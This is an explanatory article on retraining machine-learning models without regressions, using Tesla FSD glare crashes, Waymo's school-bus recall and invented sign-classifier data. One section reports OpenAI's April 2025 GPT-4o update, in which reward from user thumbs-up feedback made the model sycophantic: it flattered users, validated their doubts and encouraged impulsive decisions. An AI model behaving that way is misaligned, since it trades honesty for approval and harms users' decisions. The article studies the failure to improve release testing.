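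Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detection system at the same time. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and Tesla evidently did not claim it would have affected the other six.

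In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Counting failures in glare requires records tagged by visibility, and Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting.

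Tesla also claimed to have fixed the problem at the camera, telling investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation that glare causes. The term suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a picture that other software has processed. That could preserve contrast that the processing would discard, but it couldn't restore detail where the sensor had reached its maximum or remove fog or dust. When the agency upgraded the case, it didn't know which cars had the updated system.

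NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, makes 24 requests. The agency wants a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and an assessment for each crash of whether photon counting would have improved detection. It also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek, guessing from the title, thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches what cameras miss.

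Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is something an earlier version handled and a later one doesn't. NHTSA also asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and how different versions of the system compare. It requests any tests in reduced visibility from before and after Tesla switched to using only cameras.

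On the choice of threshold, the agency asks how often the visibility detector produces true and false positives and negatives, and what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. On restricted use, the agency asks in which conditions the system stays on, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. It cites a post in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

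Tesla's answers are largely secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its first response permanently, on the grounds that they would help competitors improve their own systems. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a later response has no public version. Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, radar and regressions.

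That memo, dated August 6, appears to be the latest public filing, and the case was apparently still open in early December 2026, with no recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. The agency can then close the case or press for a recall, which may be only a software update, as in the Waymo case discussed later.

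The public documents don't show how much more often FSD crashes in poor visibility than in clear weather, because they don't give the number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust. The July letter asks for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The documents also don't show whether more training data would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The letter does ask how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its visibility detector. Those counts could reveal a shortage of examples for that detector, but the software that failed to detect the vehicles ahead may have had different training data. To find out whether more examples would have helped, Tesla would have to retrain both systems with additional footage and run them on the recordings from the crashes.

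## Retraining without breaking what worked

Retraining on more data can fix a failure on sunlit signs, but it changes all 25 million weights, and the new model will misread some signs that the old one read correctly. If the invented company decides to collect more sunlit photographs, its engineers work through these steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a test set of sunlit signs | It comes from the same drives as the training photographs | The score is excellent, but much worse on new roads |
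| Add photographs | The new ones share more than sunlight, such as one type of sign | Errors rise on other types of sign |
| Retrain | Engineers change settings or code at the same time | Nobody can tell which change helped |
| Compare the models photograph by photograph | The team looks only at total accuracy | Drivers report mistakes that the old model didn't make |
| Apply a minimum score to each slice | A small slice passes or fails by luck | The result changes with the random seed |
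| Release to a few cars | The weather stays cloudy | The logs contain hardly any sunlit signs |
| Watch | The logs don't record lighting | Complaints arrive, but nobody can count similar cases |
| Feed new failures back | Test photographs end up in the training set | The test score rises, but drivers notice no improvement |

### Setting the test aside first

The company should choose the test roads before it sends out the cars, photograph perhaps 400 signs there in low sun, and permanently keep those roads out of the training set. This would avoid the kind of near-duplicates that may have inflated the GLARE scores. Annotators should label the signs straight away, before anyone has a stake in a new model's results.

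With 400 signs, the margin of error around an error rate of 12% is about three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to confirm a fall from 24% to 12%, but not one from 12% to 11%.

When the engineers retrain, they should change only the photographs. If they also update a software library and try a new step size, a better score could come from any of the three changes. They should also train a control model on the old photographs with a different random seed, because some answers will change even if nobody adds any data.

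### What one accuracy figure hides

The engineers run both models on the 5,000 development photographs from the earlier stage of the example, of which the old model misread 400.

| Photographs (invented data) | Old model's errors | Fixed | Newly wrong | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sun (500) | 120 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Other light (4,500) | 280 | 70 | 80 | 290 |
| All (5,000) | 400 | 140 | 90 | 350 |

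Retraining raises overall accuracy from 92% to 93%. The error rate in bright sun halves, from 24% to 12%, but there are also 90 negative flips, photographs that the old model read correctly and the new one misreads. Neither change can be seen from overall accuracy alone.

McNemar's test shows whether the improvement could be luck. Like the earlier comparison of signs in sun and under cloud, it uses only the cases with different results, here 230 photographs. The test statistic is

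(fixed − newly wrong)² ÷ (fixed + newly wrong) = (140 − 90)² ÷ 230 ≈ 10.9

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of comparisons and a value of at least 10.9 in about one in 1,000, so the new model is very probably better overall. An engineer who treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 5,000 photographs would get only 3.6 and might wrongly attribute the improvement to luck.

The same test gives 45 for the sunlit photographs and 0.67 for the others. The ten extra errors in other light could easily be due to chance, but the engineer should look at the 150 answers that changed in that group.

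Suppose 40 of the 80 new errors in other light are yellow warning signs at dusk. The development set has 250 such photographs, and the old model misread 15 of them. The new model fixes 5 of those but gets 40 others wrong, so the error rate rises from 6% to 20%. On the remaining 4,250 photographs, errors fall from 265 to 240. Retraining has created a new systematic failure, and small improvements elsewhere almost hide it in the total. Perhaps the new sunlit photographs had much the same orange light but included hardly any warning signs.

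### Answers that change for no good reason

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines "churn" as the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, and shows that higher churn means more labelling to confirm an improvement. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time and its replacement, B, 91%. At best, B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes errors on another 1% of inputs. Every change is then an improvement, and people need to label only 10 changed examples to be confident that B is better. At worst, B fixes errors on 10% of inputs and introduces new ones on 9%. Only 10 in every 19 changes are then improvements, and confirming the same gain takes almost 1,000 labels.

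A fixed test set often contains too few changed answers to show whether a new model is better than the old one. If the new version changes 0.1% of answers, a test set of 10,000 will contain only about ten changes, and at least nine of the ten must be improvements to make luck an unlikely explanation. Cormier and colleagues describe a common alternative, which is to run both models on a very large number of unlabelled examples and label only those on which they disagree. The sign company could do this with a month of stored footage. It would learn which model is better, but not how often either is wrong, because photographs that both models misread in the same way would never be labelled.

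They also tried to reduce churn by training the new model partly on the old one's outputs wherever the old one was right. Churn fell in all nine of their tests on small data sets, generally by about 20%. The chance that 100 labelled changes would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87% in one test but fell from 42% to 16% in another, so reducing churn can also remove useful changes.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights each classified 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images only one copy was right. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving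 overall accuracy.

Adding data doesn't prevent this. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but the new model got 4.0% of images wrong that the old one had classified correctly. The new model must therefore have fixed about 8.9%, so it broke nearly one answer for every two it fixed. The invented classifier broke 90 and fixed 140, which is a somewhat worse ratio. Starting from the old model's weights instead of random ones didn't eliminate negative flips either.

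Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's scores differ from the old model's:

(1 + 5c) × ½ ‖new scores − old scores‖²

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the training image correctly and 0 if it didn't. A difference is therefore weighted six times as heavily on images that the old model got right. The table shows the results of retraining a ResNet-18 on the same data.

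| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Same penalty on every image | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging 16 networks, in both versions | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging works best, but it takes 16 times as much computation for every photograph, which may be more than a car's computer can handle. Focal distillation adds no computation when the model runs, but it can reduce the benefit of new data. In the experiment with twice as many images, it cut negative flips from 4.0% to 2.9% but lost about a quarter of the accuracy gain.

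The sign company has another reason for caution, because its old model is unreliable on sunlit signs. It could drop the penalty for sunlit photographs and keep it for the rest. Dropping it for every image the old model got wrong is probably a mistake, because negative flips fell only to 5.3% when Yan and colleagues did that.

### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

The repair itself causes some negative flips. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with composite pictures called UrbanCars. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background and an object on the right. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, so an urban car might appear in an alley next to a fire hydrant. There are 8,000 training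 pictures, according to the paper's supplement, so the background and the object both clash with the car in only about 20 of them.

Li and colleagues then applied methods for removing shortcuts, sometimes giving the methods information about only the objects. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training method | Unusual object | Unusual background | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
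| Ordinary | 87% | 82% | 29% |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95% | 64% | 41% |
| Equal-sized groups, object labels only | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94% | 95% | 91% |

Both methods that used object labels raise accuracy on cars with an unusual object from 87% to about 95%. But on cars with an unusual background, accuracy falls to 64% with group DRO and to 33% with groups balanced by size. A team that knew only about the objects would not notice this drop.

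The last row shows Li and colleagues' own method, which trains several final layers, each on pictures with one kind of edit, such as a swapped background. Another layer estimates which kind of picture the input is and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. The method doesn't need labels for each picture, but engineers must know every shortcut in advance to make the edits.

Photographs from the web have the same problem. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures reduced the network's reliance on texture but slightly increased its reliance on the watermark.

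*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model in which the evidence for each answer adds up. Suppose the sign classifier associates glare with speed limits and town streets with stop signs. For a speed limit sign in glare on a town street, the face of the sign contributes 3 points towards the right answer, the glare adds 2, and the street subtracts 4. The total is +1, so the classifier is right. The company then balances its sunlit photographs so that glare no longer favours either sign. The total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, so the classifier now misreads a sign that it used to get right with the help of the glare shortcut.

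The worst case, a stop sign in glare on a motorway, still improves. Both shortcuts favour the wrong answer there, and the total rises from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others. Every group is safe once the real evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together, so engineers may not have to remove them all. In simulations, 99.4% of the changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction.

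The proof covers only the linear model, but the UrbanCars results fit it. Cars with both an unusual object and an unusual background were the worst group throughout, and their accuracy rose in every row. A company that tracks only its worst slice could therefore see steady progress while another slice gets much worse. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that tests for known shortcuts don't show whether the model now uses the right features.

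### What targeted repairs have achieved

Slice discovery tools can also help choose the new training images. Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to pick 500 extra images from the slices on which their bear classifier did worst. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added 500 random images, so more than half of the gain came from having more images. The choice mattered much more for an object detector, whose score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with the selected images but only to 0.655 with random ones.

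Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, repaired a detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Further training on all the bicycle images in its training set raised the mAP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images that matched the description of the slice raised it to 33.6. This large gain needed no new photographs, but the published figures cover only bicycles. The UrbanCars results are a reason to check whether the repair also affected detection of the people in front of them.

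The choice of slice discovery method can affect a repair greatly or hardly at all, depending on the dataset. In a comparison of repairs based on four methods, accuracy on the worst group ranged from 88.9% to 90.4% on the Waterbirds test, but from 60.0% to 88.2% on photographs of celebrities.

### A minimum score for every slice

Before a release, the company checks the new model against a list of slices. The invented classifier fails because its error rate on yellow warning signs at dusk has risen by 14 percentage points. The engineers add photographs of warning signs at dusk and retrain.

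A practical rule is to block a release if a slice loses more than, say, two points and McNemar's test shows that luck is an unlikely explanation. Blocking a release whenever any slice gets worse would be too strict. If the company tracks 40 slices, even an equally good model will look slightly worse on nearly half of them by luck, so hardly any version would pass. A small slice may have too few photographs for the test to detect a serious loss, so people should look at every negative flip in dangerous categories, such as stop signs.

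The company also needs a fixed minimum score for each slice. If each release is allowed to score half a point lower than the previous one, a slice can lose five points over ten releases without breaking the rule.

The company wanted accuracy in bright sun to be within two points of accuracy elsewhere, but the retrained model still gets 12% wrong in the sun and 6.4% in other light. If cars on the road already use the old model, refusing to release the new one would leave their drivers with an error rate of 24%. It makes more sense to treat the minimum as a condition for release and the two-point target as a condition for ending work on the sunlit slice. For a product that nobody uses yet, the company could reasonably require both before release.

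### Releasing to a few cars and collecting new failures

The safest way to release the new model is to run it alongside the old one at first, without acting on its output. Each car records the signs that the two models classify differently, and people label a sample of them. The company can then let the new model control a small number of cars.

The length of this trial should depend on how many sunlit signs the cars have passed, since driving in cloudy weather doesn't test for glare. A fault that affects one sign in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing among 300 signs, but a 95% chance among 3,000. Engineers also have to notice the fault when it appears. They have no correct readings from the road to compare against, so they have to rely on signals such as a reading that changes from frame to frame, disagrees with the map, or prompts the driver to intervene.

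The company should keep the old weights and the code that runs them, and practise restoring them. In an invented example by Kästner, a transcription start-up spends a long night trying to go back to an earlier version after a bad update, then has to rerun many customers' jobs by hand.

In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, described a large version of this loop in a keynote at a workshop on autonomous driving, covered in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*. The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarises the loop, which Tesla called its data engine. Engineers first ran a model in "ghost mode" on customers' cars and observed its predictions. They then adjusted the cars' triggers, which at the time were 221 hand-written rules for spotting scenes that might be useful for training. Human annotators labelled the images with help from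 the old radar sensors and from neural networks too large and slow to run in a car.

The sign company could write a trigger that saves a recording whenever the sun is low ahead of the car and the reading changes between frames, but it would miss any kind of scene that nobody had thought to describe.

If the company put these recordings in its development set, the measured error rate would be too high, as it would be with photographs chosen by active learning. The recordings belong in the training set, or in a separate collection of past failures that engineers rerun before each release.

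### When a test set wears out and when to stop

The frozen test set gradually loses its independence if engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose the company tries 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 12% in the sun, and keeps the one that scores best on the 400 test signs. If the versions' mistakes were independent, the winner would show an error rate of about 9% on the test set but still 12% on new signs. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still makes the chosen version look better than it is.

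Cormier and colleagues point out that a fixed test set can also go out of date because real inputs may change over time. New cameras, new signs or a move to another country would make the 400 photographs less representative.

The remedy for both problems is to collect a small fresh sample from time to time and compare the model's error rates on the fresh and frozen sets. If the rate is 9% on the frozen set and 13% on the fresh one, the company should stop relying on the frozen set for decisions, though it can still use those photographs to check that old failures haven't returned. It also helps to keep a second set that engineers use only before a release, and to record every use.

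The company can stop working on sunlit signs when the slice meets its target on fresh photographs. It should also stop if people can't read most of the signs that the model still gets wrong. Another reason to stop is that two rounds in a row have broken about as many answers as they fixed. Retraining with another random seed might then do just as well, and a different remedy, such as a lens hood or a warning to the driver, may be a better use of the money. If the learning curve shows that the next one-point gain needs thousands more photographs, the company may prefer to work on another slice.

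### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened.

The shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and a program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked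 beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

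One weakness in the A/B test, clear in hindsight, is that OpenAI's measures for such tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback it had just added to the training. A model that learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well in both training and the test. The sign company would make a similar mistake if it tested its new model on photographs from the training set.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

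OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes. These measures address the missing test and the ignored warning, but they don't establish which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that each may have played a part. To find out, it would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time.

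OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell, and a single goblin in an answer did no harm, so the habit grew gradually over several generations of models.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows how useful it was to divide the answers into slices. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 27 times its share. A reward signal used to train that personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

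## Checking a fix after release: Waymo and stopped school buses

A fix that passed its tests may still fail on the road, where engineers can't choose the situations and often don't hear about the failures. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In the US, such a bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side, and other drivers must wait. Waymo updated the software in every affected car, but the violations continued. The case didn't involve glare, but the sign company would have to judge its own repair from the same kinds of evidence.

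### An update that made an old feature misfire

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off while the red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this before the release, so the fault is an example of the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

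In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. It reached all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14, and reported no collisions.

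Waymo describes the fix as a software update that stops the cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. That could mean a change to a hand-written rule, new model weights or both. The same release also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations wouldn't show that this fix had caused it. Waymo reports that the fix passed validation but gives no details of the test.

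### Violations after the update

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a November 20 memo in which the district's lawyer complained of five violations since November 5, when Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing them until November 17, so the violations are weak evidence against the fix without a check of which software each car was running.

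By then, the district had documented 19 violations. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It was more cautious in 2026, after problems around construction zones. It told regulators that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes.

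In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described this as a test of the software. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo called it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The violations resumed on December 11, with more on December 13 and 19 and January 12, bringing the district's count to 24. Federal investigators also list a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route.

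Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are too small to confirm or refute this. The district put the average at 1.5 violations a week in its November letter, quoted in Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. About eight weeks passed between the end of the rollout and January 14, and holidays probably took up three of them. At the old rate, five school weeks would have brought seven or eight violations, and there were at least five. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about a 24% chance of five or fewer.

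### The car that stopped and asked

The January 12 incident shows why counting violations is a poor test of this particular fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed the incident from video and published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

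At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and both its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

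The hotfix was meant to keep cars from moving off when they calculated that they were in the way. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened here. The car stayed where it was until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, so the hotfix may have been working as intended. Preventing a repeat would take a different fix, such as a clearer picture for the remote worker, or a rule that keeps the car still while the stop arm is out, whatever the worker answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

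Other incidents don't fit Waymo's explanation neatly either. The case that first drew regulators' attention happened in Atlanta in September 2025. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention this incident. Hafezizadeh said that some cars in Austin passed buses without stopping at all, which sounds more like a failure to recognise the bus or its signals. Waymo's interest in recording light patterns also suggests its engineers doubted how well the cars read the lights.

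A camera on the side of a bus records all of these as the same violation. If the hotfix completely removed one cause but left the others, the total would fall only by that cause's share. The sign company could misjudge its repair in the same way. When drivers report a misread stop sign on a sunny day, the cause may be glare, a dirty windscreen or an out-of-date map, and retraining on sunlit photographs addresses only glare.

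### Most incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether the recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which every affected car had the update. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA still listed it as open in late November.

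This is clear evidence that the update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. It doesn't show whether they now do so more or less often, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The fleet may also have met more buses each week, and after months of news coverage more people were looking for violations. In these invented figures, most incidents also come after the fix:

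| Invented data | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 10 | 30 |
| Stopped buses met per week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Stopped buses met in total | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Incidents | 30 | 40 |
| Incidents per 10,000 stopped buses | 30 | 6.7 |

Here 57% of the incidents happened after the fix, yet the rate fell by more than three quarters. If the cars had met only 9,000 stopped buses after the fix, the same 40 incidents would mean the rate had risen to 44 per 10,000.

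In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also asked for the exact software version, the contributing causes and the time of any request for remote help. The public can't calculate the number of incidents per encounter, because NHTSA marks even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Mileage is public, at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but it is a poor substitute for encounters because a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus.

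### Eight months without a citation

Waymo said in reply to the recall query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is encouraging, and there is a simple way to work out how strong the evidence is.

Suppose a car passes a stopped bus illegally with probability p at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a single violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

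(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, according to the statistical rule of three.

Applying this to Waymo requires n, the number of encounters with stopped school buses. In a statement reported by Education Week (2026), the company put its school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. Suppose there were 2,000 a week, all with stopped buses, for 20 school weeks between March and early November, since few school buses run in summer. That makes 40,000 encounters, so the highest plausible rate is 3/40,000, or about one violation in 13,000 encounters. At that rate, the fleet would pass a bus illegally about once every seven weeks.

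This assumes that every violation leads to a citation, which is certainly wrong. Waymo's first known case didn't lead to one. For a citation in Austin, a camera has to record the car, a contractor's staff have to select the video, and a police officer has to decide that it shows an offence. Bus drivers there had reported no violations by Waymo cars. The district discovered them only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that places without cameras on their buses would miss such incidents.

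If only a tenth of the encounters involve a bus whose cameras would reliably lead to a citation, n is 4,000 and the limit rises to 3/4,000. At 2,000 encounters a week, that allows up to 1.5 violations a week, the number Austin complained of in November 2025, but now across every city Waymo serves. Eight months without a citation would therefore be strong evidence of improvement if most buses had cameras, but rather weak evidence if few did. Waymo could settle the question with its own recordings, which don't depend on the police.

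The rule also shows how little a short test can establish. Even if the software had handled all seven buses in the Austin parking lot correctly on every pass, n would be close to seven, because repeated passes of the same bus add little, like successive frames of the same sign. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for an n this small, and the exact equation gives an upper bound of 35% on the failure rate. A fault affecting a third of all buses would have had about a 6% chance of going unnoticed. The session may still have been useful for collecting examples of different lights.

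### Better than human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, its safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12, five had human drivers. Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, including 24 to Waymo. If the two figures cover the same period, Waymo accounts for about 0.3% of the citations. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, so to compare them we would also need the number of encounters.

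The district's police compared Waymo with individual drivers. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, whose fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. But the cars share their software, so a correction after the first violation should reach all of them, and a company that knows about a fault can reasonably be expected to prevent the next violation.

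Koopman objects to the wording of Waymo's January statement, which said the company was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than human drivers. This describes an aim, not a result. The statement also cited a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, but a car can repeatedly pass school buses illegally without hitting anyone. Later that month, Waymo's chief safety officer claimed outright that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. That may well be true, but a car could be safer than a human driver and still fail the recall's standard, which is to stay still until the bus has finished its stop.

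### Records to start before the release

The sign company can avoid most of these disputes by deciding what to log before it releases the retrained model. Its cars should record every sign they pass with the sun low, including those the model reads correctly, because the correct readings supply n. Each record needs the software version, the sun's position, the model's output and any correction from the driver or the map. Without these details, the company would struggle, as Tesla did, to count its failures in poor visibility.

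People should then check a random sample of these records, as well as the ones that drew complaints, and assign a cause to each mistake. If they check 150 different stop signs in low sun and find no misreadings, the true error rate could still be 2%. If the cars pass 5,000 such signs a week, that would be up to 100 misreadings, so the company would want to check several thousand signs before saying the problem was gone.
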